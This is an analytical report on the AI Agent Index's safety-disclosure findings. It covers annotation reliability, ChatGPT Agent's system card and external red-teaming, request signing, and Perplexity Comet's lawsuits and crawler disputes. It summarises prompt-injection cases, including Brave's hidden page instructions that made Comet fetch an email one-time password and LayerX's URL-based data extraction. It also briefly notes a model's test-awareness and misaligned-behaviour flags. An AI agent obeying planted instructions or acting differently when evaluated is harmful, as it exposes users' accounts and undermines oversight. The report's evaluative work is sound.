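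Another reading is that a blank reflects what a company is used to documenting. Enterprise vendors define safety mainly as compliance and data security, and they write for customers' security departments, which ask for certificates. They may not say whether an agent resists hidden instructions on a web page because they are used to selling ordinary business software. The Index's caution about Chinese developers would apply equally to an American vendor of invoice software.

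The University of Cambridge press release describes developers as "withholding" evidence of safety practices, but the Index can't show this. A company can only withhold test results it has, and "None found" covers both a vendor that keeps bad results secret and one that has never tested its agent. The difference matters for policy because a duty to publish would bring out existing results, but a company that had run no tests would first have to be required to test.

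Staufer and colleagues also recognise that companies could misuse the Index to make weak safety measures look legitimate. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, although one of those fields records an espionage campaign. A complete entry shows that information is available, even if some of it is unfavourable.

### What 37 disagreements say about entry accuracy

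A second annotator reviewed each entry and found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. The reviewer could see the existing entry, as GPT-5.2 could in the later check, so this low rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same rate from independent double coding would be. In that method, two people fill in the same field without seeing each other's work, and comparing their answers shows how often a different annotator would have reached a different answer.

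Even with independent coding, the percentage of agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators, A and B, independently check the same 100 fields and mark each as "found" or "none found". The numbers are invented:

| | B: found | B: none found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: found | 90 | 4 |
| A: none found | 4 | 2 |

A and B agree on 92 fields, which sounds excellent. But each of them marked 94 fields as "found", so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

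κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two people who assigned their marks at random at these rates would agree with probability 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows why it is so low. At least one annotator marked ten fields as "none found", and the two agreed on only two of them. If a study's main finding is about missing information, those ten fields matter most.

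Staufer and colleagues report no kappa, and nobody can calculate a valid one from the 37 discrepancies because the reviewers did not work independently. Many fields also contain free text, so two annotators can disagree about wording or detail while agreeing that information exists.

The effect of the 37 discrepancies on the safety results depends on which fields they were in. If we treat the reviewers as independent and assume that every discrepancy was about whether information existed, kappa would be about 0.90 across all 1,350 fields, 17% of which are blank. If all 37 were in the 240 safety fields, the reviewers would agree on 203 of those fields (85%), and kappa for them would be about 0.69. If all 37 were in fields such as price and release date, they would not affect the safety results. A breakdown by field would be more useful than the overall discrepancy rate of 2.7%.

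### How many blanks could be mistakes

A "None found" entry can be wrong even when two annotators agree on it, because both may have missed the page with the information. The companies that developed the agents were best placed to notice such errors, but few of them helped. Staufer and colleagues report a 23% reply rate, which could mean seven of 30 agents or five of 22 companies, since both round to 23%. Companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, and even they may not have checked every field.

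The entries for companies that did not answer the email remain unconfirmed. A company that had published a safety evaluation could have corrected a "None found" entry by sending a link, so silence might suggest that a company had published none, but only if the email reached someone who would have known about an evaluation and was free to answer.

The claim that most safety fields are blank would be false if the annotators could have filled 15 of the 135 blanks, because that would leave 120 of 240 fields blank, exactly half. Fifteen is 11% of the blanks, or one missed entry for every two agents. Without the incident field, eight missed entries would be enough. Several missed entries could come from one overlooked document, because a document can fill more than one field. In the AI Agent Index entry for Claude Code, a single system card fills four, so missing four documents of that kind could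 account for 16 blanks.

Checking this would take little work. Another researcher could draw 25 of the 135 blanks at random and search independently for the missing information. If 15 or more of the 135 blanks could be filled this way, a random sample of 25 would have less than a 5% chance of including none of them.

Annotation errors would affect other findings much less. The share of safety fields left blank would fall to the 8% of the other fields only if the annotators had missed information for about 115 of the 135 blanks, so no plausible number of mistakes would erase the contrast between safety and product information. The counts for individual practices are also fairly secure. The team found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no third-party testing for 23. To bring those counts down to half the sample, it would have to have overlooked internal results for ten agents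 and third-party testing for eight.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that relying only on documents in English and Mandarin may understate disclosure. This probably matters little for these 30 agents, since nearly all come from companies that sell to English or Chinese speakers, but it could matter a great deal in an index of agents from Japan or Brazil.

The choice of agents probably makes the market look better documented than it is. The team concedes that its criteria favour well-funded companies and established products, and that smaller or newer agents may disclose differently. The figures also cover only publicly available products. Staufer and colleagues point out that systems AI companies deploy only internally remain much more opaque.

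### What changed between February and May

The figures in the press release differ from those in the revised paper. The February counts by category come from an earlier caption in the paper by Staufer and colleagues, which gives the numbers behind the University of Cambridge's published percentages.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank fields | 198 of 1,350 | 227 of 1,350 |
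| Blank safety fields | 133 of 240 | 135 of 240 |
| Enterprise agents | 25 of 40 (63%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 67 of 104 (64%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 41 of 96 (43%) | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents with known incidents | 5 | 8 |

The February figures for browser and enterprise agents have their labels swapped. Five browser agents with eight safety fields each have 40 fields in total, and 13 enterprise agents have 104, but the February figures give these totals the other way round. With the labels corrected, enterprise agents have the higher share of missing fields, by 64% to 63%. The error affected the University of Cambridge press release, which states that browser agents have the highest rate of missing safety information. The revised paper corrects the labels and ranks enterprise agents first.

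That ranking could easily change. Three more blanks, which could all come from one poorly documented product, would take the browser agents to 27 of 40, or 68%, and put them back ahead. The gap between chat agents and the others is more substantial, since chat agents would need 16 more blanks to reach the browser agents' 60%.

The total number of blanks rose by 29, and 27 of those were outside the safety fields. The totals don't show whether the team corrected entries or changed how it counted them. Some fields could reasonably be counted as blank or as filled. In the Index's entry for Gemini, the interoperability field begins with "None found" and then describes two Google protocols that the Gemini apps don't support. A count of fields containing "None found" would include this one, but a count of fields containing only that phrase would not.

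The revised paper added Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow to the agents with known incidents. If the February total counted those three incident fields as blank, filling them should have reduced the number of blank safety fields from 133 to 130. The total instead rose to 135, which would mean that at least five other safety fields went from filled to blank. A reader would have to compare individual entries to find out which ones, and the full dataset on Zenodo provides the entries for the current version.

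The additional incidents also weaken the finding by Staufer and colleagues that documented incidents concentrate in browser agents. The February list had two browser agents, two enterprise agents and one chat agent, or 40%, 15% and 8% of their categories. The revised list adds one enterprise agent and two chat agents, which raises those categories to 23% and 25%. Browser agents still have the highest rate, but six of the eight affected agents belong to other categories, and the browser figure comes from two products, Opera Neon and Perplexity Comet. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how closely security researchers examine a product, so a popular agent may have more recorded incidents than an obscure one with the same weaknesses.

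### Counts that depend on definitions

The four agents with public agent-specific safety evaluations are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code would not qualify if the category required a card devoted to the product, since its entry relies on a model's system card. Staufer and colleagues apply something like that stricter definition elsewhere in the paper, where they describe ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the only two systems with a "dedicated" agent-specific card.

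Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't one of the 30 names on the AI Agent Index site. The team seems to have counted it under Gemini, because the guardrails field in Gemini's entry describes the safeguards of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Grouping related products this way would be defensible if the paper explained it. Gemini's place among the 13 most autonomous agents is still odd, because the paper uses Gemini as an example of a chat assistant that carries out one set of actions and waits for the next prompt.

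The number of agents with their own safety evaluations therefore ranges from four, on the broad definition, to one, if only a dedicated card for a product on the list counts. Such evaluations are rare on either definition, since at least nine of the 13 most autonomous agents have none. But a comparison with a later edition might be misleading. If the next team found two, it could have used a narrower definition while the industry stayed the same or even improved.

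The figures for third-party testing have a similar discrepancy. Staufer and colleagues found no information on it for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they state that such testing is documented for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Code isn't among the three, even though its entry lists a red-teaming benchmark from Gray Swan. The team may have decided that the benchmark tested the model and not the product, but the same objection would apply to the card for which Claude Code was counted among the four. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Whichever count is right, at least 23 of the 30 agents lack public evidence that an outsider tested them.

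The site classifies Browser Use as an enterprise agent, but the paper treats it as a browser agent, which leads to an error in one count. Staufer and colleagues list Browser Use and Comet as "2/5 browser agents" that offer users no easy way to intervene during a task. Of the five browser agents listed on the site, only Comet fits that description, so the fraction should apparently be 1/5.

Moving Browser Use to the browser category would barely affect the safety results. Its AI Agent Index entry has "None found" for guardrails, risks, internal evaluations, third-party testing and benchmarks. It also isn't on the list of agents with known incidents, so it probably has six blanks in its eight safety fields. If so, enterprise agents would have 63 blanks in 96 fields (66%) and browser agents 30 in 48 (63%). Enterprise agents would still have the highest share of blanks, but the gap would shrink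 from six percentage points to three.

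## Chat agents: what ChatGPT Agent's system card discloses

ChatGPT Agent is one of the few products in the Index with its own system card, so its card shows how much a developer may voluntarily publish about an agent. OpenAI released the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July 2025, the day the product launched. The agent combines the abilities of two earlier OpenAI products: Operator, which clicks and types on websites, and deep research, which searches many sources and writes reports. It can also run code in a terminal and read connected accounts such as Google Drive. Its model belongs to the same family as OpenAI's o3, and many of the card's tables compare the two.

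### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI ran some tests on the model's replies alone, some on the model with a browser or other tools, and some on the whole product with its automated monitors. The model alone can have worse results than the product, because a monitor may block something the model would have done, or better results, because tools give the model more ways to cause harm.

| Risk | What OpenAI tested | Main results |
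| --- | --- | --- |
| Disallowed content | The model's replies in long conversations | Safe in 80% (threatening harassment) to 99% (extremism) of cases |
| Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals | The model's replies to known jailbreaks | 98.7% to 99.6% safe |
| False statements | The model with browsing | 91.4% correct on factual questions, against 95.4% for o3 with browsing |
| Prompt injection | The model with a browser, without the product's other defences | Resisted 67% to 99.5% of attacks, depending on the type |
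| Acting without approval | Whether the agent asks the user first | Asked in 91% of relevant cases, and in 99.9% to 100% of critical ones |
| Harmful requests from the user | Whether the agent refuses | Refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks and 89% of high-stakes financial ones |
| Biological weapons | A version trained not to refuse, mostly with browsing; safeguards tested separately | No definitive evidence of serious help to novices, but treated as high-risk |
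| Hacking | The model with standard hacking tools, without browsing | Similar to o3; could not complete a simulated network attack unaided |
| AI research | The model on coding and research tasks | No improvement on earlier models |

The prompt injection results bear most directly on the booking agent. The model ignored 99.5% of planted instructions in tests with a text browser and artificial examples, and 95% in tests with the visual browser and attacks based on what human testers had found. It did worse against attempts to extract the user's data, resisting 78% when the data was already in the conversation and 67% when it had to fetch the data first. Operator, running on o3, had resisted 80% and 75%. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't account for filters, user confirmations and limits on the terminal's network access, but it doesn't give the figure a customer would need, which is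 for the complete product.

ChatGPT Agent also did worse on the refusal tests. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, while Operator on o3 refused 98%. OpenAI published these comparisons even though they are unfavorable to its newer agent.

### Who tested it from outside

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used the ordinary ChatGPT interface to test the version of the agent that doesn't refuse requests. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gain little from searching and combining sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depend on a thorough literature search, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Experts from the firm Signature Science found that the agent could summarise published work on biological threats but gave no significant help in designing new ones.

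FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked the safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. The UK AI Security Institute had much better access, including to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text. In four rounds of testing it found seven universal attacks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. These attacks also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system, so the card contains no retest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but the card gives no separate findings from it.

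Almost all of this outside work concerns biology. Several cybersecurity organisations tested the agent for prompt injection, but OpenAI doesn't name them or describe their attacks, to avoid helping future attackers. The outside evidence is therefore most limited on prompt injection, the risk most specific to agents. In every case, readers have OpenAI's summary of the findings, not the testers' own reports.

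### What a reader can check

Readers can check some of the card's reasoning without running new tests. In one study, people without biology training took one quiz using ordinary search and another using the agent. On questions about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax questions, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and concludes that there was none. Readers can calculate from the card's group sizes and confidence intervals that the abrin difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7 if the two groups are treated as separate. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit to novices, but a moderate one remains possible.

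This kind of check isn't possible for the prompt injection percentages because OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases. The drop from Operator's 75% to ChatGPT Agent's 67% could easily be chance if there were 100 cases per agent, but would almost certainly be real if there were 1,000. The 100% confirmation rate for financial transactions has the same problem.

Anyone who wanted to repeat the tests would run into other gaps. Some of the benchmarks are public, such as StrongReject for jailbreaks and PaperBench for research, though OpenAI used only ten of PaperBench's 20 papers. The prompt injection sets, most of the biology questions and the version of the model that doesn't refuse are private. The safeguards section summarises a longer internal report that OpenAI withholds because it could help attackers. Testers submitted 16 sets of conversations that exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for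 biological risk. For each, the company either fixed the cause or decided that the content was allowed, but the card doesn't give the number in each group.

The product also kept changing. During SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently switched from working through long chains of searches and code to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. By the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT Agent listed GPT-5.1 and other newer models as available. If the agent ran on one of them, the card's figures described a version customers could no longer use.

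### The card and the eight safety fields

The card supplies most of what the Index records about the agent's safety.

| Safety field | In the system card | In the Index entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails | Training, filters, confirmations, blocked sites, supervision on sensitive sites | Training and disabled memory |
| Sandboxing | Remote browser; terminal with restricted network access | Hosted virtual computer |
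| Risks evaluated | Wide range, from bias to biological weapons | Similar list |
| Internal safety evaluations | Methods and results | Names of tests, few results |
| Third-party testing | SecureBio, Signature Science, FAR.AI, two government bodies, unnamed firms | SecureBio |
| Benchmarks | Coding and research tests | Reference to the card |
| Bug bounty | Programme for biological jailbreaks | The same, and OpenAI's general programme |
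| Known incidents | Nothing, as the card came out at launch | "None found" |

The third-party entry is accurate but does not mention that the UK institute found seven ways through the safeguards. Staufer and colleagues also do not include ChatGPT Agent among the three systems they count as having documented outside testing, even though its entry names SecureBio.

The benchmark entry refers readers to the card for full results, but several of the main scores are elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch announcement, reports 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, where Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20%. OpenAI ran the spreadsheet test with different software from the benchmark's creators, a small detail that anyone repeating the test would need to know. To show the effect, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored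 16.8% overall in its own set-up and 18.4% in theirs.

Staufer and colleagues could fill only one safety field each for two other chat agents, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer. A customer can learn from Manus's incident field that something went wrong, but not what guardrails the product has or whether anybody tested them. Kimi isn't on the list of agents with incidents, so its one filled field must be among the other seven.

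This makes a fair comparison of the three products impossible. ChatGPT Agent's model failed to resist a third of one kind of attack in OpenAI's own tests. The Index has no internal test results for Manus, so a buyer who compared only published failures would prefer Manus, even though its model may have resisted fewer of these attacks.

### How the agent signs its web requests

Readers have to trust OpenAI for most of the card's figures. But any website owner can check one of the company's other disclosures, that the agent signs its requests to websites. The method follows RFC 9421, a general internet standard of February 2024 for signing web messages. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, sent the agent to a page on his own site and recorded what arrived. His record shows how signing works:

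1. OpenAI makes a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on the ChatGPT domain.
2. When the agent is about to request a page, OpenAI's software selects the parts of the request to sign. In Willison's record these are the website's host name, the type of request, the path of the page and a header that names the ChatGPT domain. The software adds the time, an expiry time one hour later, an identifier for the key and a random value for one-time use.
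3. The software writes all this as one string of text and uses the private key to compute a signature for it.
4. The request goes out with three extra headers. "Signature" holds the signature, "Signature-Input" lists the signed parts, and "Signature-Agent" tells the website where to find the public key.
5. The website fetches the key file, or uses a saved copy, and picks the key with the matching identifier. It then rebuilds the string from the request it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If anyone has altered the host name or the path on the way, the strings differ and the check fails.

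The key identifier in Willison's record matches the one in a sample of OpenAI's key file that the security company Castle published. Engineers at the ticketing company SeatGeek wrote their own version of the check and found that small errors could break it, such as including a web address's query (the part after the question mark) in the path or assuming a fixed order for the signed parts. Most website owners don't have to write any code, because services such as Cloudflare and Akamai run the check for them.

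Without the signature, the agent would be hard to recognise. One header it sent to Willison's site identified it as Chrome on a Mac, although another gave its operating system as Linux.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever holds OpenAI's private key signed those parts of the request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard for applying the method to bots, states that a signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* page classifies ChatGPT Agent as a bot that end users can control. A fraudster with a subscription could use it on a shop's website, and its requests would carry valid signatures, just as an honest customer's would.

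The signature also covers only part of the request. In Willison's record, it doesn't include the query or the body, where a form's contents usually go. Anyone who obtained the signed headers could reuse them for the same page until they expired, unless the website kept track of the one-time values. If someone stole OpenAI's private key, OpenAI could remove the matching public key from its file, but websites would keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refreshed their saved copies.

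OpenAI's broader claim, that the agent signs every request, is harder to verify. A tester can send the agent to a page many times and look for an unsigned visit. An ordinary website owner can't, because an unsigned request from the agent would look like a visit from somebody using Chrome. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature proves nothing about the sender.

Willison's experiment also shows how easily a tester can blame the wrong party. Soon after the agent's visit, search crawlers from Bing and Yandex requested his unpublished page, and Willison wrote publicly that ChatGPT seemed to be leaking URLs. The cause was a Cloudflare feature that he had switched on and forgotten, and he corrected the post.

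### ChatGPT Work and the cards of 2026

OpenAI now marks the launch announcement for ChatGPT Agent as outdated. In July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across a user's apps and files. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT Work builds on Codex and launched with a directory of plugins for services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the agent can work on one project for hours without ongoing supervision and that OpenAI has discontinued the Atlas browser.

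ChatGPT Work does not appear to have its own system card. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, none named for ChatGPT Work. The list isn't a full archive, so it doesn't rule out a card from July. It does include a document for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, written as an addendum to the card for another model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI offers Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex but not in ordinary chat, so ChatGPT users can use it only through an agent.

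Model cards now also include more about agents. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors for such behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. This information is useful, and the 2025 card has nothing on that scale. However, tasks that OpenAI's employees give to a coding agent may not show how ChatGPT Work behaves in a customer's email account.

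For Manus and Kimi, the Index's record ends in December 2025 and doesn't cover later versions.

The Index recorded ChatGPT Agent as the only one of its 30 agents that signed its requests, but signing has since spread. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, confirms that the browser in ChatGPT Work also signs its requests, and several services that check signatures still recognise it under the name ChatGPT Agent. The security vendor CHEQ reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026, that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June, and that Amazon added the method to a browser tool for people who build agents. *Web Bot Auth directory*, published by the website analysis company Lumar, still describes the practice as niche on the open web. These examples can't be used to update the Index's count of one in 30, because a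 crawler that indexes pages is not an agent in the Index's sense and Amazon's tool is a component of other companies' products.

### Is a model card enough?

One argument for relying on model cards is that most agents are built on a small number of models, so one good set of tests can serve every company that uses the same model. ChatGPT Agent's card partly supports this, since the agent performed about as well as o3 on tests of hacking, jailbreaks and much of the biology. Another argument is that only a model's developer can run some tests. For example, OpenAI trained a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests to find out how much the model knows about dangerous pathogens. A company renting the model from OpenAI can't normally do this.

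Tools and permissions change an agent's risk, so evaluating the model alone is insufficient, according to the AI Agent Index site. On SecureBio's literature questions, for example, ChatGPT Agent's advantage over o3 came from tasks where searching helps. OpenAI wrote at launch that ChatGPT Agent's wider set of tools and users raised its overall risk, even with the new safeguards.

A single permission can change how much risk an agent poses to its user. ChatGPT Agent could act on sites where the user had logged in and could complete purchases after asking. According to OpenAI, the Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work could not sign in to websites or make payments when it launched. Even if both products used the same model, ChatGPT Agent would expose users to losses that the Cloud browser's restrictions prevent, whatever the model's refusal rate. Yet OpenAI discloses these restrictions on a page about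 firewall settings, where few buyers would look.

The two arguments apply to different risks. A model card is the right place to report dangerous knowledge and hacking skill, which depend mostly on the model and are expensive to test. Approval steps, default permissions and resistance to prompt injection depend on the product. A short supplement to the model card could cover these, with the agent's version and results for the whole product with its defences switched on. OpenAI already publishes addenda when it updates a model, so the format would be familiar.

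Even a good agent card would cover only the settings its developer chose to test. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that organisations can choose which tools and plugins ChatGPT Work may use, and can authorise sensitive actions in advance. A company that had authorised the agent to make purchases without asking could learn little about those purchases from a 100% confirmation rate in OpenAI's tests.

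## Browser agents: Perplexity Comet's disclosures and outside tests

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, an AI search company. It is built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, and has an optional assistant that can read pages, click and shop for the user. Comet is a good case for checking whether a company's disclosures are true, because outsiders have tested Perplexity's statements about its products or challenged them in court.

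### What Perplexity publishes

Perplexity publishes the names that two of its bots send to websites. According to Known Agents' guide for website owners, *What is PerplexityBot?*, PerplexityBot follows links across several pages, while Perplexity-User visits a page to help answer a user's question.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots*, a post from August 2025, contrasts the bots of the early web, which indexed sites under rules set by the sites' owners, with assistants that act for a user. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes the post's main claim, that such agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". Perplexity uses this claim to justify letting the agents ignore robots.txt.

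Comet's privacy settings include a switch labelled "Allow Comet to access your browser history", which is on by default. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Perplexity* (2026), a report on a lawsuit over this switch, Perplexity tells users below the switch that data stay on their device by default and go to the company only when a task they requested requires it. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* summarises the company's privacy notice of 23 October 2026, under which Perplexity records the browsing history of users with a synced account, depending on their settings, but does not access certain browsing information that Comet stores locally. It is hard to tell from the two texts what data leave the computer when the switch is off.

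Perplexity has also published research on prompt injection, including the BrowseSafe paper of November 2025. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a later benchmark, classes BrowseSafe as a test of detection, meaning whether software recognises a malicious page. Other benchmarks measure what an agent does after reading one. A detection score alone doesn't show how often attacks on Comet users would succeed. For example, if a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious pages, 3% of the attacks succeed if the agent obeys three of the ten missed pages, and 10% succeed if it obeys all ten.

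### What the Index could not find

Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluations, third-party testing or benchmark results for Comet. They also found no documentation of sandboxing or other containment beyond measures against prompt injection. They acknowledge Perplexity's research on those measures, but found no published methods or results for safety tests of Comet itself.

The Index rates Comet at L4 to L5, its highest autonomy rating, and Comet lacks the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive actions. Test results would be especially useful because users have so little opportunity to catch a mistake. Perplexity has published none, so the only public evidence of how Comet behaves comes from outsiders.

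### Prompt injection reports from Brave and LayerX

Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested whether a web page could take control of Comet's assistant. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) summarises the result. Brave's researchers hid instructions from the user on a page and then asked Comet to summarise the page. The assistant followed the instructions and acted on other sites, for example by fetching a one-time password from the user's email.

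The same-origin policy in ordinary browsers guards against this kind of attack by stopping code on one website from reading the user's data on another. The policy doesn't help if the assistant itself reads the first site and then opens the second, where the user is already logged in, because the browser treats both visits as the user's own.

LayerX, a browser security company, reported a second weakness in 2025. Staufer and colleagues describe it as an attack that uses a web address to extract data from services connected to Comet. They cover both reports in their case study but don't say whether Perplexity fixed the flaws. A buyer would need to know that, along with which version each company tested.

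The two demonstrations show that such attacks could work on the versions tested, but not how often they would succeed or whether Comet was more vulnerable than its rivals. Fixing the attack in Brave's example would not show that Comet was safe from similar ones. According to *Building Browser Agents*, defences that rely on detecting attacks usually make them less likely to succeed without eliminating the whole class, and even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account.

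Estimating a failure rate takes many attempts. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025), which cites the Comet flaw as a motivation, describes a platform that automates them. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to find the ones that make it fail. A language model helps generate malicious pages, and the platform tries them on the assistant in a live browser. If researchers ran the same pages through Comet and its competitors, they could compare failure rates, which isolated demonstrations don't allow.

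### Cloudflare's experiment with undeclared crawlers

The internet services company Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity stays out of websites that refuse it access. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025) describes two conditions. In one, the site's robots.txt file disallowed the visit. In the other, robots.txt had no such rule, but the site responded with a page refusing access. Cloudflare then watched for further visits under any name.

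Cloudflare reported that, in addition to visits from Perplexity's declared crawlers, it saw crawling under generic browser names that it attributed to Perplexity. In the same test, ChatGPT fetched robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed the visit. It also stopped when it received a page refusing access, and Cloudflare saw no follow-up visits under other names in either case.

The comparison with ChatGPT is the most useful part of Cloudflare's test because it is easy to attribute a visit to the wrong party. Willison briefly did so when search crawlers visited his unpublished page. If unrelated crawlers had been finding Cloudflare's test pages on their own, some would probably have appeared after ChatGPT's visits too. But a comparison with one product can't rule out every other explanation.

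Perplexity replied that Cloudflare could not tell a legitimate assistant from a malicious scraper. It also addressed its use of third-party crawlers, which Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* reports as one of the tactics Cloudflare had described. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* concludes that the company reframed the main accusation without disputing it, describing the visits as fetching results for users in real time. That reply doesn't explain why the visits came under generic names.

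Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result. About a month earlier, it had announced that it would block AI crawlers by default. Cloudflare also said in its post that its bot management product recognised all the undeclared crawling it observed. This claim is weaker than it sounds because Cloudflare couldn't count any crawling it had failed to link to Perplexity. Its commercial interest doesn't make the logs false, and any website owner can repeat the basic test on a small scale.

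Cloudflare tested Perplexity's crawlers, not its browser, which is the more serious limitation for judging Comet. The Index discusses the experiment in its case study of Comet. The experiment is fair evidence of the company's conduct but weak evidence of how Comet reaches a page, because Comet requests pages from the user's own computer.

### Should an assistant obey robots.txt?

Companies' statements about web conduct often don't cover their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that for six of the 30 agents, the company explicitly states that its crawlers respect robots.txt. Those statements may not apply when a user sends an agent to a page. For 16 agents, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from bots) or how the agent reaches web pages. The maker of Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems.

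Perplexity has a reasonable argument when a person asks about one particular page, because the person could have opened it in Chrome without consulting robots.txt. The argument is less persuasive when one question leads software to fetch many pages the person never named. Website owners can lose income in both cases. During its dispute with Amazon, Perplexity itself remarked that AI agents don't have eyes to see advertising.

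Even if an assistant is allowed to ignore robots.txt, that alone doesn't entitle it to hide what it is. A human assistant phoning a hotel can say who they work for, and ChatGPT Agent similarly identifies itself by signing its requests.

### Amazon's suit over identification

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer and for refusing to stop. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents but later resumed it with the agents disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

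TollBit, a company that sells bot-traffic services to publishers, supports part of this in its *State of the AI Bots* report for the second quarter of 2025. It found that Comet appeared to request pages from the user's own computer, so the requests came from a home internet address and carried Chrome's name. TollBit also gives an innocent explanation, that Comet is built on the same software as Chrome. The report shows that a website would have trouble recognising Comet, but not whether Perplexity meant to deceive anyone.

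A website that blocked both names that Perplexity publishes, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, would therefore still admit Comet. An index that recorded the two names would be accurate, but readers might wrongly conclude that websites can recognise all of Perplexity's agents.

The Index paper makes two mistakes about the case, though neither affects the Index's findings. Staufer and colleagues cite the complaint as a filing in the Western District of Washington. The cover of EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and four other organisations submitted in support of Perplexity, gives the same case number but lists the court as the Northern District of California and the judge as Maxine Chesney. The paper's case study of Comet also says only that Amazon "threatened legal action", although Amazon had sued before the Index's cutoff.

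In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's store, citing "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken a federal computer fraud law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon put the order on hold and threw it out on 4 August. The law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool and the user is accessing Amazon's computers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court accepted Perplexity's view of who is acting, but it didn't decide whether an assistant should identify itself, and Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service.

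The opinion also describes how Comet works. When a user asks the assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Customers who let the assistant shop should therefore assume that Perplexity's servers receive whatever the window shows. The judges wrote that the assistant can't work wholly independently, because it needs both the user's direction and these instructions. This is compatible with the Index's high autonomy rating, which concerns how much the user has to do during a task.

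But a court opinion doesn't prove how the software works. Rijo reports that the clearest technical account came from the brief by EFF and its partners, which stated that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. The judges found this consistent with both companies' descriptions, but they were ruling on a preliminary order, before any trial. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

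By then the Ninth Circuit had refused to change its ruling. Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had trimmed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The appeals court's account of how Comet works on a user's own computer may not settle those claims if the mobile version works differently.

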